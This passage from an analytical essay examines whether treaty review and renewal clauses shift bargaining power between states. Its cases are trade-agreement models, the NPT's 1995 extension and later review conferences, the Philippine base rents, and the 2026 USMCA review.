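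Maggi and Staiger (2011) set out the full model in a draft with the same title. An importing government chooses between free trade and protection. Its gain from protection is uncertain when it signs the agreement, for example because nobody knows how hard its industries will lobby. Both governments later learn the size of the gain, but a court cannot verify it, so the contract cannot permit protection whenever the importer gains more than the exporter loses. The governments can still renegotiate, and the contract determines what each will get if the talks fail.

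Suppose that protection would bring the importer 9 and cost the exporter 10, so free trade is better for the two together. Suppose also that waste adds a quarter to the importer's cost of making any payment. Under a property rule that gives the exporter the right to free trade, the importer would have to pay the exporter at least 10 for permission to protect. With the waste, this would cost the importer at least 12.5, more than the 9 it would gain, so it keeps trade free and nobody pays anything.

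Under a liability rule with damages of 6, the importer can protect at a total cost of 7.5 and come out 1.5 ahead. The exporter would lose 4 even after receiving the damages, so it is willing to pay up to 4 to prevent this. The importer needs at least 2, because after waste that leaves it the same 1.5 it would gain by protecting. They therefore agree on free trade in return for a payment between 2 and 4. A weak importer gets close to 2 and a strong one close to 4, of which about 1 is wasted.

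Unequal bargaining power favours property rules because, under a liability rule, a stronger importer extracts larger payments for leaving trade free, and larger payments waste more. When a property rule is the best choice, the governments never renegotiate it, so the stronger one has no opportunity to extract payments. The draft proves this result for a stronger importing country, while the published article states more generally that "asymmetries in bargaining power favor property over liability rules".

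Bargaining power here means skill or stamina in negotiation, which determines how the parties divide a surplus. In the earlier example, A and B had equal bargaining power, and A's advantage came from its outside option. The two advantages can add up, since a state with a good outside option may also be better able to wait.

Maggi and Staiger look for the rule that maximizes the two countries' combined payoff, but they note that the choice of rule also affects how that payoff is divided. If two countries trade in two similar industries, each importing in one and exporting in the other, a property rule gives them equal payoffs even if one is the weaker bargainer, while a liability rule leaves the weaker one worse off. They therefore expect developing countries to be wary of reforms that would let governments buy their way out of trade obligations, and find this broadly consistent with the positions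 WTO members have taken.

Property rules have a drawback too, because they are rigid. If the importer's gain from protection turned out to be 30, the exporter could demand anything from 10 to 24 for its consent. Under the liability rule the importer would pay only 6, and much less would be wasted. Maggi and Staiger find that liability rules are better when uncertainty is large enough. Even then, the best level of damages is below the exporter's full loss, because part of each payment is wasted.

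Negotiators can also weaken the importer's threat by promising it a small reward for keeping trade free. If the contract in the example guaranteed a payment of 2.5, the importer would keep 1.875 after the waste, which is more than the 1.5 it would gain by protecting. The promised reward leaves a strong importer worse off because it could no longer credibly threaten to protect unless it received 4.

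An early GATT dispute ended in a bargain of this kind. India complained that Pakistan's export charges on jute discriminated against it. Pakistan agreed to remove the discrimination, and in return India cut its own export tax on coal. India made a concession to get treatment that, by its own account, the rules already guaranteed. Such deals seem to have become rarer. Maggi and Staiger cite a count of 56 tariff renegotiations in the 1980s and only eight between 1995 and 1999. Most legal scholars think the system moved from liability rules towards property rules over its history, which in the model would mean fewer renegotiations. This is only a correlation, and Maggi and Staiger say the cause of the shift is not obvious.

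Maggi and Staiger's results apply only loosely to review clauses. A treaty that continues until every party agrees to change it works much like a property rule, while one that a state can leave by providing known compensation is closer to a liability rule. But in their model, no party grows stronger or dismantles anything between signing and renegotiation. They note that in models where parties make such investments before renegotiating, the chance to renegotiate can reduce the total gains, whereas in theirs it never does.

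The case for property rules also depends on what a court or arbitrator can do. *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring* (Staiger 2014) presents a later version of the model, in which a court can estimate the importer's gain from protection. A property rule, sometimes with exceptions, is best when the court's estimates are accurate, and a liability rule is best when they are poor and uncertainty is large. *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar 2016) uses a different model, in which the best arrangement lets a government depart from its obligations and pay only the damages that an arbitrator sets. In that model, a property rule is not an optimal way to allow such departures.

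## The case that review gives weaker states a hold on stronger ones

A rich and well-armed state may still need things that only weaker states can give it, such as their votes, their restraint or the use of their land. While a treaty is in force, the weaker states are bound by their promise to provide these things. On this view, a review or renewal date helps them because it is the only time they can lawfully hold back until the stronger state offers more.

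This fits the bargaining example in the previous section, where expiry favoured the state that would do better without a deal. That is sometimes the smaller state, since a country that owns a deep harbour may lose less from failed talks than the foreign navy that uses it. But the weaker side still needs something it can withhold without hurting itself more than its partner.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main test because its obligations are so unequal. Non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons when they joined, while the nuclear powers' promise in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament had no deadline. The non-nuclear states therefore needed some way to make the nuclear powers keep that promise. In *The NPT and Options for Its Extension in 1995*, George Bunn, an American lawyer who helped negotiate the treaty, describes the review conferences as a support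 for Article VI.

### Why non-nuclear states resisted a permanent treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty and wanted it to last for ever. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts that gave it "unlimited duration" and allowed withdrawal only under a supreme-interests clause.

In October 1967, Italy's delegate told the disarmament talks in Geneva that a permanent treaty would be an "iron corset", liable to burst when conditions changed, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). He proposed a fixed term of unspecified length, after which the treaty would renew itself for every party that had not given six months' notice. A dissatisfied government could leave at the end of a term without claiming an emergency, and the treaty would continue for the rest.

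Switzerland wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to run for a fixed period, followed by a conference to decide on renewal. It argued that non-nuclear states could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own weapons. Graham quotes the Swiss note in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) and adds that West Germany also opposed a permanent treaty, while Canada supported one.

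Some of these governments wanted insurance more than leverage. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Italy, Germany and other West European states doubted that the treaty would stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and did not want to remain bound if others built them with impunity. Their reasoning is close to Koremenos's explanation of fixed terms. The Swiss position is better evidence for the leverage view, since under it renewal would depend on what the nuclear powers did.

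American diplomats replied that an end date would itself encourage proliferation. They argued that inspectors could detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons but not earlier preparations, so governments unsure of one another's plans would start preparing before the treaty ran out. According to a declassified record from the National Security Archive, an Italian diplomat said he had never quite understood this "eight months pregnant argument" until then.

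In January 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union offered a compromise that became Article X(2) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After 25 years, a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for a series of fixed periods. If they chose a single period, the treaty would expire at the end of it.

Italy also wanted to broaden the review conference already in the draft. It backed a British proposal to have the conference check whether the parties were achieving the purposes in the treaty's preamble, which include disarmament. The final text included the proposed wording.

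Article X(2) does not mention what happens if the parties fail to choose. Graham, then a lawyer for the US arms control agency, argued from the negotiating history that the treaty would continue. Egypt, for example, had accepted the compromise on condition that it could not end the treaty after 25 years. But India and Nigeria had told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. If Graham was right, the treaty's critics could not threaten the nuclear powers with expiry just by blocking a decision. They would instead need a majority for a short extension.

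### The bargain of 1995

The nuclear powers went into the 1995 conference wanting a permanent treaty with no conditions. The treaty had 178 parties, so they needed 90 votes. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, report that 116 states spoke in the opening debate. About 80 supported permanence in some form, ten opposed it and seven proposed alternatives. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, concluded from his consultations that a majority supported permanence, but that many of those states wanted much more on disarmament and most hoped to avoid a vote.

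Some concessions came before the conference opened. Each nuclear power issued a new declaration about not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and the Security Council noted the declarations in a resolution on 11 April. The Acronym Institute also reports announcements of further weapons withdrawals.

At the conference, South Africa proposed pairing a permanent extension with a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. Dhanapala brought together 25 delegations to negotiate the details. Meanwhile, Canada collected signatures for a one-sentence decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. Canada had 65 signatures by 1 May and reached 90 only on 4 May. Rauf and Johnson attribute the delay partly to Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, which feared that if they signed too soon, the sponsors would force the extension through before the talks on principles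 had finished. So some of the pressure on the nuclear powers came from governments that were prepared to accept a permanent treaty.

By the deadline of 5 May there were three proposals. Canada's had 103 sponsors. Mexico's proposed permanence with recommendations attached. Eleven non-aligned states proposed successive 25-year periods, renewed automatically unless a majority decided otherwise, and eventually found only three more sponsors.

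The states that opposed making the treaty permanent did not agree on an alternative in time. Egypt would not endorse any option without progress towards bringing Israel into the treaty, and Nigeria wanted one short extension. Indonesia and Iran favoured repeated extensions, but settled on 25-year periods only in late April, after the conference had begun. Dhanapala later told the interviewer Michal Onderco that the Western states had offered no "halfway house" either.

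The nuclear powers could now have won a vote, but they still had a reason to negotiate, because a permanent treaty would carry less authority if a large minority had voted against it. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, note that the parties wanted a consensus if possible. Rauf and Johnson estimate that the concessions persuaded perhaps a third of the parties to accept permanence without a vote. The weaker states were therefore bargaining with their acquiescence, which mattered less to the nuclear powers than a deciding vote would have.

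They got three things in return. A decision on principles and objectives called for a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, immediate negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. A second decision strengthened the review process by providing for a conference every five years, with three preparatory meetings before each. These meetings had dealt mainly with procedure, but would now discuss substance and make recommendations.

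The third concession was a resolution on the Middle East. Fourteen Arab states had submitted a draft on 9 May that criticised Israel by name, and the United States rejected it. After talks that involved President Clinton, then in Moscow, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a milder text supporting a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Rauf and Johnson call this resolution the Arab states' minimum condition for accepting permanence.

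The conference adopted the whole package without a vote on 11 May, but a day later it failed to agree on a final declaration about how well the parties had carried out the treaty. Some non-aligned governments, resentful of the pressure on them, refused to endorse a declaration without stronger language on disarmament, which the nuclear powers would not accept.

### Whether permanence spent the leverage

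Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, described the goal as "permanence with accountability". Non-nuclear states would give up the chance to end the treaty, and in return the nuclear powers would answer for their progress at every review. When the conference president returned in 2010 to deliver the *Statement of Jayantha Dhanapala*, he recalled that the nuclear powers had argued that permanence was vital to disarmament because it would make the future predictable.

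The parties immediately disagreed about what they had adopted. Graham, by then an American ambassador, told reporters that the extension was legally binding while the decisions on principles and reviews were only "politically binding". According to the Acronym Institute, Indonesia insisted that all three were equally important, and Iran spoke of a "conditional indefinite extension". Dhanapala (2000) also denies that the extension was unconditional, because the parties would not have agreed to it without the rest of the package.

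Graham has the better legal argument. Article X(2) let a majority choose a duration, but adding conditions would have required an amendment and therefore the consent of every nuclear power. The record of the negotiations supports Dhanapala's point about the politics of the bargain, but that point gives a disappointed state no remedy, because the treaty remains permanent even if the nuclear powers break the promises of 1995.

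Some scholars see the outcome as an American victory. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that the United States outmanoeuvred the other parties and "seized control" of the non-proliferation regime. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Permanence with Accountability* (2020) is more sympathetic to the bargain, but concludes that accountability has still not been achieved.

States have a poor record of keeping these promises. Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including China, Russia and the United States, had still not done so in 2026. Negotiations on nuclear material for weapons never began. The US-Russian reductions of the early 1990s slowed, and the START II treaty of 1993 never took effect.

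Non-nuclear states could not obtain the information they needed to judge progress. The 2000 conference called for "regular reports" on disarmament, but France and the United States resisted treating this as a new requirement. Over the next decade, Russia and China were the only nuclear powers to submit any. In 2010 the conference asked the five nuclear powers to agree on a standard reporting form. A group of non-nuclear states had one ready by the next year, with spaces for the number and type of warheads. The nuclear powers declined to use it and produced a glossary of nuclear terms instead. All five submitted reports in 2014, but one analysis found that the reports had only their tables of contents in common.

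A fixed term would not necessarily have worked better. Under the non-aligned proposal, the next decision would have come in 2020, and the treaty would have continued unless a majority voted to end it. Most non-nuclear states would have been reluctant to vote that way, because the treaty also stops their neighbours from building nuclear weapons. Rauf and Johnson think the powerful states underestimated how many governments already valued the treaty for their own security. A threat to end it would have hurt those governments too.

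The treaty's first 25 years also suggest that an end date has the most effect when it is close. At every conference from 1975 to 1990, non-nuclear states complained about the lack of progress on disarmament, and the nuclear powers gave them little. The nuclear powers made their concessions in the weeks before the decision of May 1995. The end of the Cold War may also have contributed to those concessions, and test-ban negotiations had been under way since 1994.

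### Eleven conferences

The parties have held eleven review conferences, and four of them agreed on a final declaration.

| Year | Final declaration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | The parties supported the treaty but expressed "serious concern" that the arms race continued |
| 1980 | No | They disagreed about whether the nuclear powers were meeting their disarmament duty |
| 1985 | Yes | They kept disputes over nuclear tests and attacks on reactors out of the declaration and recorded them separately |
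| 1990 | No | They disagreed about a test ban |
| 1995 | No | They made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a review of disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | They adopted 13 practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | A dispute over the agenda used up more than half the working time |
| 2010 | Yes | They adopted 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament |
| 2015 | No | The United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
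| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed about a sentence on Iran |

Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, which describes the early conferences in detail, lists the 1995 conference as having adopted a declaration. Rauf and Johnson, who both attended it, state that it did not.

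The successful review conferences of 2000 and 2010 suggest that non-nuclear states kept some influence after the treaty became permanent in 1995. The nuclear powers made their most detailed promises after that date, including an "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. They were much less willing to carry out those promises or report on them. Non-nuclear states can apparently win commitments at a review conference without the threat of expiry, but they have found no way to enforce them.

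### The failure of 2026

The eleventh conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early to leave time for bargaining. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, count five drafts including the original, and the last was labelled the fourth revision, although the president later spoke of "four versions", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

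Much of the deleted text was about disarmament. The first draft had criticised the expansion of arsenals, called for a successor to New START, and included the principle that indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, which is central to the 1995 bargain. The last draft contained none of this. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments.

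The plan for better reporting also became weaker. Earlier drafts required the nuclear powers to present national reports in interactive sessions during every review cycle. The final draft required this only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

Non-nuclear states won one argument. The United States tried to delete the passage supporting the test-ban treaty, but a large majority insisted on keeping it. The final draft still included a call for the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty and refrain from testing.

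Viet issued the last draft at midnight, at the start of the final day. He had dropped paragraphs on North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia plant to bring Russia and others closer to agreement. A paragraph on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries was also removed. Only one paragraph was still in brackets, which marked it as disputed. It expressed concern about states that broke their inspection agreements, and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

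The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and also objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Viet could have put the text to the conference and made one of them block it in public, but instead he announced that there was no consensus. He told reporters that the delegates had difficulties with other sections as well, but that the sentence on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure.

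The American delegation then proposed adopting the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused. China argued that the conference could not pick one part out of a package. The parties therefore lost even the weakened reporting plan, although the dispute over Iran was unrelated to it.

Both Iran and the United States benefited from the consensus rule. Iran could stop the conference from singling it out, although it was far weaker than the United States and had few defenders on inspections. But it could not use its veto to obtain a condemnation of the attacks. The rule suited the nuclear powers better, because they mostly wanted to avoid new commitments and could do that with a veto.

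### What failure costs

The failure had no legal effect. The treaty remains in force for its 191 parties, which will hold another conference in 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, stressed after the meeting that all the treaty's obligations still applied.

The parties lost a chance to reaffirm the promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010, as Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, but the value of doing so is doubtful. Article VI already requires negotiations on disarmament, while the draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) criticises the nuclear powers for rejecting language that the treaty itself contains. By endorsing the draft, non-nuclear states might have made it easier to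 argue that dialogue was enough. Elbahtimy noticed that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the conference adopted the draft.

Elbahtimy still rejects the argument that the treaty can do without agreed outcomes. He thinks its strength depends on its political authority and on governments' willingness to keep investing in it, and that three failures in a row have damaged both. Such damage is plausible but hard to measure. A few critics have urged non-nuclear states to consider leaving the NPT. States that want to protest can also join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which governments negotiated in 2017. But a state can join the ban and stay in the NPT, so joining puts little direct pressure on the nuclear powers.

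Failure also harms some states more than others. A breakdown in 1995 would have left the nuclear powers with a treaty whose duration was in dispute. The breakdown in 2026 left them with the permanent treaty they had wanted and no new obligations. Non-nuclear states could punish them for a failed review only by withdrawing from the treaty or losing interest in enforcing it, and either would put their own security at risk.

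### Rent for the Philippine bases

The Philippines had military bases, which were easier to withhold. In 1947 it gave the United States a rent-free, 99-year lease on bases including Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay. A later agreement shortened the lease to end in 1991. After that, either side could end the arrangement on one year's notice, according to the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank.

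In 1979 the two governments added a clause requiring a "complete and thorough review and reassessment" of the agreement, including its duration, every five years. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement Further Amending the Above-Mentioned Agreement* (1980) contains the clause and a letter from President Carter promising his "best effort" to obtain $500 million from Congress over five years, half of it as credit for buying American weapons. Country Studies' *Political Economy of United States Military Bases* gives the totals promised then and at the next two reviews, from which the yearly averages can be calculated.

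| Year agreed | Amount promised | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $500 million over five years | $100 million |
| 1983 | $900 million over five years | $180 million |
| 1988 | $962 million over two years | $481 million |

The promised price rose almost fivefold in nine years, before adjusting for inflation. The Philippines had asked for more in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Philippines Sign Bases Pact* puts the Philippine demand at $1.2 billion a year, which matches the $2.4 billion for two years in Country Studies. Time's *How Much for The Bases?* reports an opening demand of $2.3 billion a year, which may be a two-year figure mistaken for an annual one. The first American offer was $360 million.

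These figures exaggerate what the reviews achieved. American aid had already risen well above the 1983 promise after Corazon Aquino replaced the dictator Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, reaching $352 million in 1988. The new deal was about 37 per cent higher than that. Washington wanted to support Aquino's government regardless of the reviews. Congress also had to approve the money, and by May 1990 it had still not approved $96 million of the total, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

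The approaching end of the lease probably gave the Philippines more bargaining power in 1988 than the review clause did. A new constitution had made expiry a more serious threat, because it banned foreign bases after 1991 unless the Philippine Senate approved a new treaty. But the United States could also threaten to leave, and Secretary of State George Shultz warned during the talks that it would have to close the bases if Manila did not lower its demands.

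Then, in June 1991, Mount Pinatubo erupted and buried Clark in ash. The United States abandoned it and offered to pay for Subic Bay alone. Its negotiator, Richard Armitage, was ready to pay $250 million a year for seven years. The Philippine government, now desperate for money, accepted $203 million a year for ten. When the American ambassador asked Armitage whether the Filipinos felt he had muscled them, he replied, "We did muscle them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Overplayed Hand in Bid to Hold Onto Bases*.

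The treaty needed 16 votes in the 23-member Senate, but on 16 September senators rejected it by 12 votes to 11. American officials admitted they had underestimated how much Filipinos disliked the terms. The United States lost its largest naval base in Southeast Asia, which ended the rent it paid the Philippines.

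## Does the result depend on what happens if no one agrees?

The three views of review clauses disagree about whether the default outcome decides who gains, whether renegotiations usually weaken agreements or extend them, what happens when power shifts before the review date, and whether reviews change how governments behave. The default outcome affects the answers to the other three questions because it determines what each side loses by refusing to agree.

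One party refused to renew the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) in July 2026, so by default all three parties got ten more years under the existing terms.

### A compromise over a five-year sunset

The USMCA replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994, which had no end date and no scheduled review. Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative during Donald Trump's first term, did not want another "eternal" trade agreement. The administration proposed that the new one lapse after five years unless the parties renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected, as did much of American business, because companies would be wary of investing in a market that might close so soon. *USMCA review reviewed* (Brookings Institution, 2026) describes Article 34.7 as the compromise.

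Under that article, the USMCA ends on 1 July 2036 unless all three heads of government confirm in writing that they want another sixteen years. If they had all done so at the first joint review, the next review would have come within six years. If any of them does not confirm, the three trade ministers must review the agreement every year until 2036, though the leaders can still extend it at any time.

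At the review, each of the three governments can withhold renewal, but none can change the terms without the consent of the other two. A government loses little by refusing to renew, because it can change its mind whenever it likes. A government that hopes for concessions therefore has little reason to agree at the first review.

Under the original American proposal, a refusal would have ended the agreement in 2025. In the earlier bargaining example, the weaker state was exposed if the agreement expired and protected if it continued. Under Article 34.7, the agreement continues for a decade after a refusal and then expires.

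### What followed the American refusal

The United States declined on 1 July 2026 to join Canada and Mexico in extending the USMCA, but all existing rights and obligations stayed in force, including the low tariffs and the rules for settling disputes, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). By then, the United States was negotiating only with Mexico and had held two rounds of talks.

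The main US demand concerns rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from North America to qualify for the agreement's low tariffs. The United States wants to raise the requirement for cars from 75 to 82 per cent, with 50 per cent of the value made in the United States, according to Miami Herald's *U.S. Aims To Raise North American Auto Content To 82%*, which cites Reuters. The USMCA has never had a minimum for a single country. At least two carmakers estimate that the change would cost them about $2 billion a year each, according to La Opinión's *Ford, GM y Stellantis cuestionan las nuevas reglas del T-MEC* (2026).

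Accounts differ on whether the United States has formally asked for 50 per cent US content. El Economista's *Se aceptará negociar regla de origen solo si se mantiene regional* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, proposed it at the first round in late May. But Marcelo Ebrard, Mexico's economy minister, said afterwards that he had only read about it in the press, according to Opportimes' *The United States Has Not Requested a 50% U.S. Content Requirement*. The ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, could not find the figure in any published government text. The demand is still probably real, because Reuters reported in May that the proposed texts included a minimum share of American content, and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, publicly rejected such a minimum in July.

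Sheinbaum countered that Mexico would accept a regional requirement of up to 90 per cent, higher than the Americans had asked for, as long as Mexican parts counted in the same way as American ones. Mexico has also created a system for screening foreign investment in sensitive industries and improved its monitoring of steel and aluminium imports, according to El Financiero's *Acuerdo comercial entre México y EU 'casi' está cerrado* (2026). In return, it has asked the United States to cut its 25 per cent tariff on cars that do not qualify for preferential treatment to between 5 and 10 per cent.

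Talks with Canada went differently. On 20 July, Trump ordered an extra 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, from wine to cement, saying Canada discriminated against American products. The Canadians then asked for a comprehensive deal on tariffs, according to The Irish Times' *'Don't take the deal'* (2026). By 18 August the two sides had agreed on an outline, and Trump delayed the tariffs for three days so officials could finish the text.

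Canada was ready to remove its remaining retaliatory tariffs on American steel, aluminium and cars if the United States made large cuts to its own tariffs. It would also encourage its provinces to put American alcohol back on sale, according to Xinhua's *Why the latest round of Canada-U.S. trade talks collapsed?* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had raised the possibility of reviving Keystone XL, a cancelled oil pipeline that Trump wanted.

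The American side wanted more. *Canada rejected US trade deal over 'unfair' and 'uneconomic' demands* (Güngör, 2026) lists demands reported by the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper. They included a 25 per cent tariff on Canada's steel exports, doubling to 50 per cent above a limit of 4 million tonnes, and an overhaul of Canada's licensing system for dairy products. The Irish Times adds that Canada would have had to match American steel tariffs on other countries, even those it already had trade agreements with.

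Carney ended the talks on 21 August, blaming last-minute changes by the Americans. Greer accused Canada of making new demands and going back on its commitments. The tariffs took effect the next day, and Canada announced matching ones.

By early December neither partner had signed anything. Mexico was closer, and both governments hoped to announce an agreement at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 December. Greer said in November that the United States and Canada were "fairly close on finding a landing zone", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. trade chief sees progress in Canada talks, raises China concerns* (2026). Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, hoped for an interim deal but conceded that it might not remove every tariff. CityNews' *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message* (2026) also reports that Trump had threatened to raise tariffs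 on Canadian cars and car parts to 50 per cent on 1 January, but had not yet ordered it.

### How much of the leverage came from the clause?

After the United States refused to renew, its partners offered concessions, but most of these seem to have been a response to other pressure from Trump. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the stronger party gains from a review.

The agreement Mexico hopes to sign in Florida would not extend the USMCA. Sheinbaum said on 4 December that it concerned American tariffs on cars, steel and aluminium, and that the review was a separate process, according to Excélsior's *Acuerdo que se firmará con EU en el G-20 es sobre aranceles*. Canada's offers also seem to have been about tariffs rather than the review. Canada asked for a deal after Trump ordered new tariffs, and it wanted tariff relief in return.

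There has been less progress on the treaty's own terms. Greer told senators on 22 July that he hoped for interim arrangements with both countries by the end of the year, but that rules of origin and labour standards would have to wait until 2027 (Lawder and Green, 2026). The main exception is Mexico's offer of 90 per cent regional content, though Sheinbaum tied it to how the United States calculates tariff discounts.

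History also suggests that the United States did not need the clause. Lighthizer demanded 50 per cent American content during the NAFTA renegotiation, when no review was due. He dropped the demand in March 2018 but still got the regional content requirement raised from 62.5 to 75 per cent. He could rely on NAFTA's six-month withdrawal right, which Trump repeatedly threatened to use, and on new steel and aluminium tariffs. More recently, Japan, South Korea and the European Union accepted American tariffs of 15 per cent on their cars, though none had an agreement with the United States that was due for renewal.

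The United States could leave the USMCA within six months, so withdrawal is a nearer threat than expiry in 2036. But the threat may not be credible. In *The United States Has Opted Not to Extend the USMCA*, a set of comments that Diego Marroquin Bitar and others wrote for the think tank CSIS, Kellie Meiman Hock of Georgetown University argues that the economic damage makes withdrawal unlikely. Canada and Mexico supply a third of the manufacturing inputs that the United States imports. Expiry would do the same damage but would be politically easier, because a president could let the agreement run out by doing nothing and would not have to take responsibility for a decision to withdraw.

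The clause did give the United States some things that tariffs could not, including a date and an agenda. In January 2026, Mexico agreed to begin formal talks on "structural and strategic reforms" in the context of the review, according to USTR's *Readout of Ambassador Greer's Meeting with Mexican Secretary of Economy Marcelo Ebrard* (2026). Without a scheduled review, Mexico could more easily have replied that the parties had settled those matters in 2020. The clause also gave the United States something to offer Canada. The August proposal included an announcement of formal USMCA negotiations, according to Greer's statement in NPR's *U.S.-Canada trade talks collapse minutes before deadline for tariffs to take effect* (2026).

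Tariffs and the clause can also reinforce each other. Since March 2025, Trump has exempted many goods that meet the USMCA's rules of origin from tariffs that other countries face. Expiry of the agreement would therefore hurt Canada and Mexico more than it would have in 2020. The tariffs of August 2026 had the opposite effect. They apply even to Canadian goods that meet the USMCA's rules, according to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026). Each such tariff makes the agreement less valuable, so Canada has less reason to make concessions to renew it.

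The USMCA continues until 2036 even if its members don't agree to extend it, so Canada and Mexico should have been able to wait. Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than seven years before the agreement does, and the IELP Blog suggests that the decision could pass to a later administration. Some in Canada evidently found waiting attractive. But Kapelos, Ha and Walsh (2026), in *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later*, report that the country's top negotiators argued in private for an early deal, because waiting out Trump's last two years would be too painful. Their concern was the harm from tariffs during those years rather than the agreement's expiry.

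The same default takes pressure off the United States. According to the IELP Blog, the administration is unlikely to change its mind, because refusing to extend the agreement may do little economic harm in the near term. The clause therefore allows a long stalemate over renewal while the real bargaining is about tariffs.

Tariffs also let the United States deal with its partners one at a time, because a tariff deal needs only two signatures, while an extension needs all three. El Cronista's *Claudia Sheinbaum buscará un acuerdo arancelario de "largo plazo" con EEUU* reports that Sheinbaum said Mexico would have preferred three-way talks and that the United States had chosen to negotiate separately. If Mexico signs first, Canada will be under more pressure to follow.

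### Accountability and its price

The Brookings commentary argues that regular reviews make governments defend a trade agreement and update it before resentment builds up. This defense of the clause has little to do with leverage. Congress largely ignored NAFTA after approving it, except when disputes arose. Voters kept hearing criticism of the agreement at every election, and by 2016 both main presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it.

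American law partly supports this argument. The trade representative's office must report to Congress at least 180 days before a six-year review, setting out its recommendations and whether it supports an extension. It must also report at least 70 days before each annual review. Schwesig and Scharf (2026) note in *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review* that the office opened a public consultation on 2 October for the 2027 review.

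These duties make the US government answerable to Congress but do much less for Canada and Mexico. Mexico brought 13 complaints to the 2026 review, mostly about tariffs and other American trade measures, according to Infobae's *Sheinbaum y Trump podrían firmar un acuerdo comercial el 14 de diciembre* (2026). The three trade ministers must consider each country's recommendations, but any one of them can block joint action.

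The first review also strayed far from the agreement. According to the Brookings commentary, public discussion was largely about tariffs, migration and fentanyl, at the expense of subjects such as digital trade. The commentary attributes this to how governments used the review and finds no need to redesign the clause. But the clause is also at fault, because Article 34.7 lets a government withhold renewal for any reason, which encourages governments to make unrelated demands.

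The main harm from annual reviews is uncertainty for investors. A car plant that opened in 2028 and ran for twenty years would spend about eight of them under the USMCA and twelve after the agreement's scheduled end in 2036. Its owners have to plan for that date now, even though the governments do not. Marroquin Bitar expects firms to delay expansion or invest elsewhere, and thinks the damage will be hard to see because it will consist of plants that are never built.

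So far, the effect on investment is mostly a prediction. The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026), published almost five months after the American refusal, says only that companies "may hesitate to invest". By contrast, La Opinión reports that manufacturers' purchasing needs rose by 26 per cent in the first five months of 2026, as firms looked for regional suppliers to replace Asian ones. But that was before the refusal, and purchasing is not the same as building plants. Even a clear fall in investment would be hard to attribute to the clause, because Trump's tariffs hit the same industries during the same period.

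Uncertainty may also affect the three countries unequally. A company that mainly wants to sell to Americans can avoid the risk by building its plant in the United States. If enough companies do this, the United States gains from refusing to renew even if its partners concede nothing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has made clear that he wants to move car production out of Canada, according to The Irish Times.

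American suppliers would lose some business too. Between a quarter and a third of the value of US imports from Canada and Mexico originated in the United States. For this reason, Juan Carlos Baker, a former Mexican deputy trade minister who also contributed to the CSIS comments, expects American companies to press the White House for a settlement if the uncertainty continues.

### Fish and energy between Britain and the EU

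The Trade and Cooperation Agreement has governed trade between Britain and the European Union since January 2021. It has no end date, but two important parts of it were due to expire on 30 June 2026.

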